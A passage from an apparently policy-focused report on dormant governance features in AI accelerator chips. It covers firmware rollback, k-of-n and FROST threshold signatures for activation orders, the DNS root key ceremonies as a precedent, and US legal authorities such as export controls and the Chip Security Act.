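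*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scenario in which very restrictive devices would first be used in selected data centers that run only approved, already trained models. Those sites would also suit the early stages of an activation, because a failure there would interrupt a service that other servers might be able to take over. A failure during a training run could halt thousands of chips working on one task.

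If rollback protection raises the chip's version ratchet before version 8 has started successfully, and version 8 is faulty, the chip can no longer run either version 7 or version 8. A safer procedure is to keep both versions in memory, start the new one, run a self-test and only then raise the ratchet. An uncooperative owner might interrupt the process before the last step to keep the option of returning to version 7. The authority could therefore refuse a new license until the chip's attestation report showed that the ratchet had risen.

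The ratchet does not protect against flaws in approved firmware. Petrie notes that owners could exploit a faulty release indefinitely on chips whose ratchets still allow it. He recommends thorough testing before each release, review by outside auditors and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. If a feature uses a fuse, the manufacturer should finish these tests before any customer's chip writes the fuse.

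The authority could also rehearse activation every year with an update that imposes no limits. This would find faults before an emergency, as an IBM customer's test of backup capacity does. It would also show how many chips confirm the update and how long their owners take to install it, although owners who cooperate with a rehearsal may refuse a real order.

### Switching the feature off again

To remove the cap, the manufacturer would release version 9 without it. Delivery would be much easier this time because owners would want the update. The manufacturer should write and test version 9 before anyone activates version 8. Otherwise, if the cap turned out to block legitimate work, owners would have to wait for new firmware while their chips stood idle.

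This procedure fails if the authority no longer exists or has lost its keys. The activation order could include an end date, after which the cap would lapse unless the authority renewed it. An owner would then benefit from speeding up the chip's clock, whereas under a license the owner benefits from slowing it down, so the clock would have to resist both.

The timer would remain after the cap was removed, so the chip would still need a new license every 90 days, even with no rules to enforce. If the authority disappeared, the chip would stop working when its last license ran out, whether or not the cap was active. The authority could prevent this by issuing a final license with no expiry date, but it could then no longer compel that owner to accept another activation.

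## Dividing control of activation among several key holders

A chip checks the signature on an activation order before accepting it. If a single private key can produce that signature, whoever has the key controls the dormant feature in every chip that accepts the signature. In the earlier example of 5 million accelerators, that is $250 billion of equipment. A thief could copy the key, a government could force its keeper to sign, or the keeper could act alone. The keeper could also lose the key. Chips that need fresh licenses, as in Petrie's off-switch, would then eventually stop. A chip whose governance features are all dormant would keep running, but nobody could ever activate them.

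Extra copies of the key protect against loss but make theft easier. Under k-of-n approval, the chip accepts a change only after at least k of n named holders approve it. This can reduce both risks. The chip can check for k separate signatures, or the holders can jointly produce one signature from shares of a single key.

### Separate signatures counted by the chip

FlexHEG, the design that puts a guarantee processor beside the accelerator, uses separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure as pseudocode. The processor stores the number k and a list of authorized signers with a public key for each. When an update arrives with a set of signatures, the processor works through these steps:

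1. It computes a hash of the update, which would change if anyone altered the file.
2. It takes a signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer, so no holder can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and adds one to the count if the signature is valid.
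5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

The pseudocode is for approving firmware, but the same check would work for a small activation order. Holders can sign weeks apart without contacting each other, and anyone with the signed file can see who approved it.

Proving that a holder did not sign something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that contains the holder's private key. Such proof would help catch a government that secretly extended the old firmware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each holder's key inside its own guarantee processor, though nobody has worked out the details. The processor would number everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions.

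Requiring several signatures adds little to the size of a chip, because one circuit can check them in turn. Changing who holds the keys is harder in Petrie's off-switch, which wires the public key into each of its thousands of blocks so that nobody can misconfigure it. A list of signers wired in the same way would be permanent, while keeping the list in one rewritable place would create the same weak point as a single latch.

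### One signature made from shares of a key

The alternative relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders so that any k of them can recover it, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 5x. The holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder can't find the secret alone, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

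For a larger threshold k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real schemes use arithmetic modulo a very large prime.

The holders can also recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5:

1.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 22 = 7

The weights depend only on which holders take part. A threshold signature uses this fact to sign a message without ever assembling the key.

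Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a current scheme. A coordinator chooses at least k holders to take part. In the first round, each of them generates two secret random numbers and publishes a commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder i then computes a signature share:

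zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

where:

- dᵢ and eᵢ are the holder's two random numbers
- ρᵢ ties the share to this message and this set of commitments
- λᵢ is the holder's weight
- sᵢ is the holder's share of the key
- c is a hash that covers the message

The coordinator adds the signature shares. The total is a valid signature under the group's single public key because the weighted key shares add up to the private key, so the chip checks it like any other signature. The coordinator learns no secrets and could not forge a signature even by colluding with k − 1 holders.

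The random numbers must be new each time, because reusing them can expose the key. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that holders check what they are signing. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the coordinator could send them an activation order labeled as a routine test.

A trusted dealer can generate the key, hand out shares of it and delete the original, but a dealer who secretly kept a copy could activate every chip alone, and the chips could not detect this. Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each holder generates a random secret, splits it and gives every holder one share. Each holder then adds up the shares it has received to get its share of the key. The key is the sum of all the secrets, and nobody has ever known it. The FROST specification describes only the dealer method and leaves distributed generation to other protocols.

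| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the chip | n public keys and the number k | One public key |
| Work for the chip | Up to k valid signatures to count | One signature to check |
| Can outsiders see who approved? | Yes | No, unless the signers keep and publish a record |
| Replacing a holder | The chip must accept a new list | The holders make new shares, and the chip does not change |
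| Different thresholds | The chip applies a different k | The holders need a separate key for each threshold |
| If one holder refuses to sign | Another can sign instead | The signing run fails, and the coordinator starts again with other holders |

A threshold signature suits a chip whose public key is hardwired, because the group can change its members without changing the chip. But old shares still work together, so if enough former holders to meet the threshold kept theirs, they could sign an order that every chip would accept. Rival governments would probably prefer separate signatures, which show who approved an order and don't require the signers to take part in a joint signing process.

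### How many approvals to require

A higher k makes wrongful activation harder, but it also raises the chance that too few holders can sign a legitimate order. If each holder independently has a probability p of being in some condition, the chance that at least k of n are in it follows from the binomial formula:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, which covers theft, coercion and misuse, and a 90% chance of being available when an order needs signing. For a 2-of-3 rule, the chance of wrongful activation is

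3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The same formula with p = 0.9 gives the chance that enough holders are available, which is 97.2%.

| Rule | Chance of wrongful activation | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 90% |
| 1 of 3 (three copies of one key) | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 99.98% |
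| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 97.4% |
| 7 of 7 | Less than 0.0000001% | 47.8% |

Requiring approval from five of seven key holders, rather than two of three, makes wrongful activation about 1,200 times less likely and slightly raises the chance that a legitimate order succeeds. Requiring all seven would make wrongful activation nearly impossible, but a legitimate order would fail more than half the time.

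These figures assume that the holders fail independently, but allied states' failures are linked because they may buy the same security equipment, share the same intelligence and decide together whether to sign. If three of the seven holders always act together and are compromised together, the chance of wrongful activation under a 5-of-7 rule rises to 0.07%, more than 100 times the figure in the table. Availability falls to 89.7%, because the other four holders can't reach five signatures without the alliance. If five of the seven are allied in this way, the rule performs like a single key, with a 5% chance of wrongful activation and 90% availability.

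A shared technical flaw has a similar effect. If one flaw had a 0.1% chance of exposing every holder's key, that risk alone would be over 160 times the 0.0006% in the table. The holders should therefore use equipment from different suppliers, which costs more but may improve security more than adding an eighth or ninth holder.

### Choosing the holders

The manufacturer is an obvious candidate for key holder because it already signs firmware and guards keys. But if the chip accepts ordinary firmware with only the manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer could send an update that skips the count of approvals and activate the features alone, even under a 5-of-7 rule. Changes to the code that checks approvals therefore need as many signatures as activation. The manufacturer could still issue other updates alone, provided they cannot alter that code.

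A national regulator can connect activation to a public legal process. However, a foreign buyer may see a regulator and a manufacturer from the same country as a single key holder. The Clipper chip's two key-holding agencies similarly belonged to one government.

Giving the buyer's government a key would reassure buyers, but it might also let that government block an order meant to restrain it. An agreement between rivals could hardly work without this arrangement, but a country using dormant features to enforce its own export controls would probably reject it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen. A manufacturer could use the same method to give each market its own set of key holders. But a resold chip would keep its original key holders, so buyers could look for secondhand chips with the most lenient ones.

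An international body would be less closely tied to one government, but it would still need staff and a building in a host country, whose police could enter it. No such body exists for AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* instead expects the key holders to be major states or blocs, with their public keys installed when the device is assembled. Smaller states could share one key as a group, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

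Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the design's requirements, argued that a quorum of key holders should be able to change the quorum. One country or a small group could then start the system and add others later without making new chips. A treaty body founded after the chips were sold could also take over. However, nothing would force the original holders to give up control, so early buyers would have to rely on a promise that they would.

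### Who gains a veto

If activation needs k of n approvals, any n − k + 1 holders can block it by refusing. Under a 5-of-7 rule, it takes three holders to block activation. Compromised holders can block a legitimate activation as well as approve a wrongful one. The chance that at least three of the seven are compromised is 0.4%, about 600 times the chance of wrongful activation. This bias toward keeping the feature off suits buyers who fear wrongful activation, but not governments that fear a rival will block a necessary order.

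*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that a small set of major states approve every rule change unanimously. This protects each state from the others, but the key holder most willing to accept risk limits how strict the rules can be, and each added holder slows agreement. Under majority voting, a coalition could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or threaten to do so to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. A state unsure whether it would be outvoted might still prefer a supermajority rule, because no single state could then block everyone else.

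A nested rule can give each side a veto without making either side depend on a single key. Suppose two rival blocs each have three keys, and activation requires two from each bloc. If the holders fail independently, the chance of wrongful activation is 0.7% × 0.7%, or about 0.005%, and availability is 97.2% × 97.2%, or 94.5%. If the holders within each bloc fail together, the chance of wrongful activation is only 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode counts signatures from a single list, but they note that the approval logic can include more complex rules.

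A veto is more dangerous once the chips need regular licenses. A state that had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing every renewal. With the extension option in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a majority of holders, or even one, could keep the current rules in force. Operating licenses could require a signature from only one of several major states, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused.

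### Different thresholds for different changes

Petrie and Aarne propose requiring a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a setting within a fixed range. The table uses illustrative numbers to extend this idea to a dormant training cap with seven holders.

| Change | Approvals needed | Holders who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the cap | 5 | 3 |
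| Adjust the cap within a published range | 4 | 4 |
| Tighten the cap beyond that range | 5 | 3 |
| Extend the current rules for 90 days | 3 | 5 |
| Deactivate the cap | 4 | 4 |
| Change the holders or the thresholds | 5 | 3 |

Tightening a cap can be as serious as activating one. Lowering it from 10^26 operations to 10^20 would stop most useful training, so a simple majority of key holders should not be able to do it. Buyers can see from the published range, in advance, how far a simple majority can move the cap.

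Deactivation is a remedy for abuse or error, so it should be easier than activation. But the holders who voted against activation should not be able to reverse it on their own. If activation requires approval from five of seven holders, at most two can have voted against it, so deactivation should require at least three approvals. Requiring four means that at least two holders who approved activation must change their minds.

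The rule for changing the list of key holders must be at least as strict as every other rule. Suppose there are seven holders and activation takes five. If four could change the list, they could replace the other three with allies and then activate. If changing the list took six, losing two keys would freeze the list permanently. Requiring five for both actions avoids both problems.

Both FlexHEG papers and Dalrymple also consider permanently limiting future rules in ways that no majority could reverse. For example, the chip could always allow a basic level of computation. Petrie and Aarne point out that too high a level weakens governance, while too low a level makes the guarantee almost worthless.

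### The internet's root key

The closest working example is the key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Since 2010, operators have signed the DNS root so that other computers can detect forged answers. The servers that check these signatures, called validating resolvers, rely on the public half of one root key. Like an activation authority, the root's managers must protect a single key that other people's equipment relies on.

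IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the private key. The officers come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with the bodies that run the root. They insert their credentials into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the key, and enough of them must stay while the key is active. According to slides by Filip, one of the officers, there are two groups of seven. Key ceremonies take place four times a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California, and are recorded on video. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by another community representative, explains that the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Outside witnesses attend to help maintain public trust.

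The officers' smartcards all use the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. The security comes from guarded rooms, safes and the need for three people to be present.

Unlike in FROST, the module in this arrangement contains the whole key. The three-officer rule limits who can make the module sign, but someone who extracted the key would not need the officers. Dividing the key or using separate keys removes this weakness. The weakness matters more if the likely attacker is the government of the country where the module is located.

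The root's threshold is also low because its operators need high availability: they must sign every quarter, and failing to do so would eventually break name lookups. With the probabilities assumed earlier, a 3-of-7 rule gives 99.98% availability. Activating a governance feature would be rare and drastic, so a higher threshold makes sense.

The root operators use a higher threshold for recovery. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and it takes five of them to reconstruct it. IANA asks each of them to prove every year that they still have their share.

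### Lost keys and departing states

A dormant authority might not sign anything for years, so its holders could lose keys without noticing. If each holder has a 3% chance per year of losing a key, there is a 6.3% chance that at least three of the seven keys are gone after five years without checks. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the remaining holders could then neither activate the feature nor replace the missing keys. If the holders tested their keys every year and replaced any that were lost, the risk over five years would fall to about 0.4%.

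IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats lost and stolen keys differently. The key's operators can still use a stolen key to sign a notice revoking it, but they can't do this with a lost key, and resolver operators should then add the new key by hand. IANA aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice of the change. It can wait that long because the root zone will have at least 33 days of signatures in reserve.

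A chip with a governance feature can't let its owner install a new key by hand, because the owner could then install their own. Any backup method for replacing the key holders has to be in the chip before sale, for example as a second list of holders whose only power is to replace the first list.

Planned replacement takes longer. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many resolvers automatically accept a new key after seeing it signed by the current key for a set period. The operators published the latest root key in January 2025 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. Shortly before the switch, Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* described the process as smooth and predictable. According to the Japanese registry JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), the change went ahead on schedule, but there were reports of affected systems. The operators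 plan to revoke the old key in January 2027.

The key holders might change several times while a chip sits in a warehouse. An activation order could include every signed change to the list of holders since the chip was made, and the chip could check them in sequence. But until it received these changes, the chip would still accept the original holders' signatures. Anyone who collected five of the original seven keys could give it a false history that appointed different successors. IANA requires its operators to destroy retired private keys. An activation authority would need the same rule, and rival states would need some way to verify compliance.

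If a state leaves an agreement that uses a 5-of-7 rule, the other six can remove its key from the list, but chips that miss the update will still count its signature. If the rule requires unanimity, the departing state could veto its own removal. The agreement should therefore let the other members remove a state that has given formal notice that it is leaving, and the chips need that exception in their approval logic from the start. Even then, chip owners in the departing state could ignore the new list unless their chips need licenses.

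### Emergencies and quantum computers

Dalrymple wants chips to be able to receive new policies about every 10 minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. The root ceremony is far slower. IANA's policy requires that the operators be able to hold one with 30 days' notice. A treaty body could keep its key holders on call, but fast electronic signing gives them less time to check an order and may expose their keys to a network.

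Under a 5-of-7 rule, four holders could sign an emergency order in advance so that any one of the other three could complete it. But whoever has the file would then need only one of those three signatures, which raises the chance of wrongful activation to 14.3% under the earlier probabilities. A safer option is to let three holders impose a temporary limit that ends after a few days unless five approve it. That limit would still have to reach the chips, so faster signing achieves little if the chips renew their licenses every 90 days.

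Signing in advance works better for turning a feature off. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) plans for ceremonies to produce alternative sets of signatures for going ahead, waiting or backing out, only one of which takes effect. The holders of an activation key could likewise sign the activation and deactivation orders at the same meeting, and store the deactivation order under guard in case the feature fails.

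A large enough quantum computer could break the signature methods now in common use, including FROST and the ECDSA method in Petrie's main design. An attacker could then calculate private keys from the public keys and forge every holder's approval, however high the threshold. Dalrymple recommends building hardware for quantum-resistant signatures into the chip, because it might be needed before the chip wears out. This is fairly simple if holders sign separately, since each can use any method the chip supports. However, quantum-resistant signatures are much larger. One made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA, so five approvals would take about 12 kilobytes. That is small enough not to matter for an activation order, but the circuits that check the signatures would also need more space, which matters if a chip contains thousands of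 these circuits.

Updating the signature method later is risky because the chip has to authenticate the update with the old method. The change must therefore reach every chip before anyone can break that method. The DNS root's signature method has never changed, and ICANN's plan to change it runs from 2027 to 2030, including almost two years in which the operators sign with both methods while resolvers adapt. The new method will be ECDSA, which does not resist quantum computers. An accelerator might be obsolete before a change that long was complete. Petrie suggests building several methods into each chip, some of them quantum-resistant. A chip could also require each holder to sign with both an established method and a quantum-resistant one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

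## Legal authority to order activation

The key holders' signatures determine whether a chip accepts an activation order, but do not give anyone the legal right to issue one. Congress has passed no law about activating features in chips already sold, so the US government would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. It could order a manufacturer to sign an activation, an owner to install it, or exporters to sell only chips that will accept one later.

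| Law | Manufacturer must sign | Owner must install | Exporter must sell only chips that accept activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Indirectly, as a condition of future export licenses | If the export license required it, or when the chip's user or use changes abroad | Yes |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Doubtful | Possibly, where a foreigner has an interest in the chip | Possibly, though export law is the usual route |
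| Defense Production Act | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| All Writs Act | Only to support an existing court case | Only to support an existing court case | No |

No court has ruled on any of these uses, so the entries are inferences from the statutes and from cases about other products.

### Conditions on export licenses

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a license before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The law also applies after the first shipment, to re-exports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and to in-country transfers, which ECRA defines as a change in the item's user or use within the same foreign country.

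Commerce can attach conditions to an export license, such as a requirement that the buyer install any activation update within 90 days of a published order. The exporter would have to tell the buyer about the condition in writing, and a buyer who ignored it would break US export law. Anyone who used or serviced the chips while aware of the violation would also break the law. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which for 1,000 chips at $50,000 each is $100 million.

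The government has less control over chips that were exported without a condition requiring activation. However, export rules treat firmware as software, so sending an update to a foreign data center is an export. Commerce could require a license for ordinary updates and replacement parts, and grant it only for owners who had activated the feature. It might also argue that an owner who switched from running finished models to training new ones had changed the chips' use and needed a new license. None of this affects a US company that buys chips and keeps them in the United States, because it never needs an export license.

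Federal law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to identify bills that impose mandates, or enforceable duties, on private companies. When CBO reviewed the Chip Security Act in May 2026, it did not count new conditions on export licenses as mandates, because under current law no applicant can presume that Commerce will approve a license. It did count the bill's requirement that companies without a license hand over information about chips. CBO expected those companies to have the information already, so the cost would stay below the 2026 threshold of $214 million.

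CBO was classifying costs under budget law, so its view does not settle whether a condition is constitutional. But its reasoning helps explain why a condition set before sale is a stronger basis for activation than an order issued afterward. A company applying for an export license is asking for permission it may not get, and it can decline the terms. An owner who bought a chip with no such terms already has the property, and by ordering activation the government would take away part of the owner's use of it.

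On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models after their release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on July 1. Anthropic could comply alone because it still controlled access to the models, whereas a chip manufacturer would need thousands of customers to cooperate. Because the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, it is also weak evidence of how a court would judge the power.

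### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make one kind of condition a legal requirement for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8, 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had seven cosponsors from both parties.

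Cotton's text would require Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate location verification on covered chips before export, re-export or in-country transfer. Within a year, Commerce would also have to assess what other mechanisms to add, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it would have two more years to require it. The text does not mention kill switches, but a study of how to modify smuggled chips could easily have led to one.

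Huizenga's July 2025 draft, another version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), removed that part of the study and changed one deadline from 180 days to one year. The available copy runs deleted and inserted text together, but a clean discussion draft from August 29, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), confirms the one-year deadline and the removal of both study topics.

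Both drafts added a disclaimer. The July version says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The August version keeps the same examples but replaces "directing" with "requiring".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said the bill would scale up "best security practices" and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions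 and notes that the revised bill has longer deadlines and says Commerce "may", rather than "shall", require further mechanisms.

On June 28, Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The table compares the versions. Its entry on kill switches in the March text comes from *Action Alert* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, which supports the bill.

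| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, August 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Location verification | A reliable check for illegal diversion, as far as practicable | A reliable check for illegal diversion, in line with Commerce's recommendations to Congress |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
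| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years |
| After the assessment | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Disclaims any requirement | Required mechanisms must not affect chip function, according to FDD Action | Disclaims any direction to require them |

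Under the March and June versions, further mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after enactment, because the bills allow two years for the assessment and two more for acting on it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reported that critics considered the original six-month deadline unrealistic, because major design changes typically take two to three years. The later versions address this objection partly by reducing the hardware requirements. Under the June amendment, a "chip security mechanism" can be a periodic on-site audit, a US company's attestation that it can account for all its chips, or a timed location check that uses software. Commerce could therefore meet the first requirement without changing the chips. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

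The disclaimer is weaker than some descriptions suggest. CSIS wrote that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and FDD Action wrote that the rule "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect function. The June text says only that the section does not direct Commerce to require such features, and adds that the section does not limit Commerce's other enforcement authority under ECRA. A future administration could therefore argue that it may still require a kill switch as a condition of an export license, although the disclaimer would help a company argue that Congress did not intend this.

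A dormant license check has no effect on the day of sale, but it "may hinder" the chip after activation, so it seems to fall within the disclaimer. A dormant usage meter that only produced reports would probably fall outside it. Commerce could consider such a meter in the second stage, and the disclaimer about physical changes would not apply because it covers only location checks. The June text also lets the first-stage requirements vary by region and company, so Commerce could demand stronger mechanisms where it thought smuggling was more likely.

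The second stage would have little effect on chips already sold. Like the first requirement, it would apply only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so a chip sold in the first year might never have to include the further mechanisms. The section also does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. To have an activation option for chips sold in those early years, a government would have to make the dormant feature part of the first requirement.

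Companies would also have limited ways to challenge the rules in court. The June amendment treats a violation of the rules as a violation of ECRA and adopts ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. Companies could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce would have to publish proposed rules within 270 days and ask for public comment. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and harmed national security, and if export controls had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

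As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to becoming law. In July, the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill was set to include it alongside two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, endorsed the chip bills on December 3 and had not signaled support before then, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed, and expected the final text within days. Its wording could differ from the June amendment.

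House members also proposed a companion amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that would write into ECRA a license requirement for exporting advanced chips to countries of concern. An administration could not then drop the requirement by changing a regulation, so Commerce would still have licenses to which it could attach conditions.

### Emergency powers over property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) comes closest to letting the government order an accelerator's owner to activate its dormant features. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president may then prohibit, or "direct and compel", the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, if the property or the person holding it is under US jurisdiction. This covers a Chinese company's accelerators in a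 Virginia data center, but not an American company's accelerators that serve only American customers. If the American company rented them to a foreign customer, the government might claim that the rental contract gave the customer an interest in them.

Recent rulings suggest that courts will read IEEPA closely. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority added that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim such a large economic power. The statute's text supports an activation order better than a tariff because it lists "use" among the things a president may compel. The government would still have to show that compelling "use" covers making owners install software that permanently changes their property.

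The dispute over TikTok shows the advantage of a specific law. In 2020, federal judges blocked orders against the app because the orders probably exceeded the powers granted by IEEPA, which protects the exchange of information and personal communications. Congress passed a law in 2024 aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it against a free-speech challenge in January 2025. A statute on dormant features would give an activation order a stronger legal basis than a general emergency power, though the statute would have to survive its own constitutional challenges.

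Presidents have mostly used IEEPA to prohibit transactions. Under rules based on it, Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from sending software updates to US customers from September 29, 2024. A similar ban could be enough for chips that depend on expiring licenses, because the government could forbid the manufacturer to renew the licenses under the old terms, but it would not affect chips whose governance features are fully dormant.

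### Ordering a manufacturer to sign

A manufacturer may refuse to sign an activation order because its customers would object. The president would need a statute to overcome the refusal. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

One possible source of authority is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them ahead of other work. The government could place an order for an activation signature and pay for it. But Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, and a manufacturer could say it does not sell activation. The strength of that argument might depend on whether the manufacturer had already signed test activations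 for customers.

The Defense Production Act also lets the government collect information from industry. A 2023 Biden administration order used this power to require reports on AI training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Requiring a company to report is much less intrusive than requiring it to alter its customers' property. The act gives companies that obey an order some protection from damages claims, which would matter to a manufacturer if its customers sued. But Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so a government could not assume they would be in force years after the chips went on sale.

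The other candidate is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

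The government tried the same approach with Apple in 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had an attacker's iPhone but not its passcode. On February 16, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write firmware for that phone that would stop it from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Only Apple could supply this firmware, because the phone accepted only firmware that Apple had signed. Apple refused. It told the court that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that forcing it to write and sign code would violate its right to free speech.

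On February 29, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had not done so, and that courts could not use the All Writs Act to grant it. The government withdrew the California case on March 28 after someone else unlocked the phone. No appeals court ruled on the question, so each side can still cite a decision in its favor.

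Apple's argument about the burden would be weaker if it came from a chip manufacturer with a dormant feature. Apple would have had to write new software, while the chip manufacturer might only have to sign a small file for a function it had already built and tested. Building in a dormant feature therefore makes a manufacturer easier to compel. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving up sole control of the keys, because an order to a company that holds one of seven keys would produce only one signature.

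The All Writs Act is still a poor basis for a general activation. It lets courts issue orders in support of cases already before them, but does not let judges create regulations. A court might order a manufacturer to activate a meter on one defendant's chips during a smuggling case. An order to cap training on 5 million chips, most of them owned by people not involved in any case, would be very hard to justify under the statute.

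### CALEA as a model

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) avoids most of these problems by requiring the capability in advance. Telephone companies must be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the government. To listen to those calls, investigators need a court order or other lawful authority under a different statute. A wiretap order for a criminal investigation generally names a target and lasts up to 30 days, after which investigators must ask for more time.

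Several of its provisions would suit dormant features:

- **Human control.** An interception on a carrier's premises must involve an employee of the carrier as well as lawful authorization, so the government cannot start it remotely on its own.
- **Design.** Law enforcement agencies cannot dictate the design of equipment or forbid a company to adopt a particular service. Companies can meet the requirement in their own way.
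- **Suppliers.** Equipment manufacturers must make the necessary functions available to carriers at a reasonable charge.
- **Cost.** Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to equipment installed by January 1, 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment, although they could ask for relief if compliance was not reasonably achievable.

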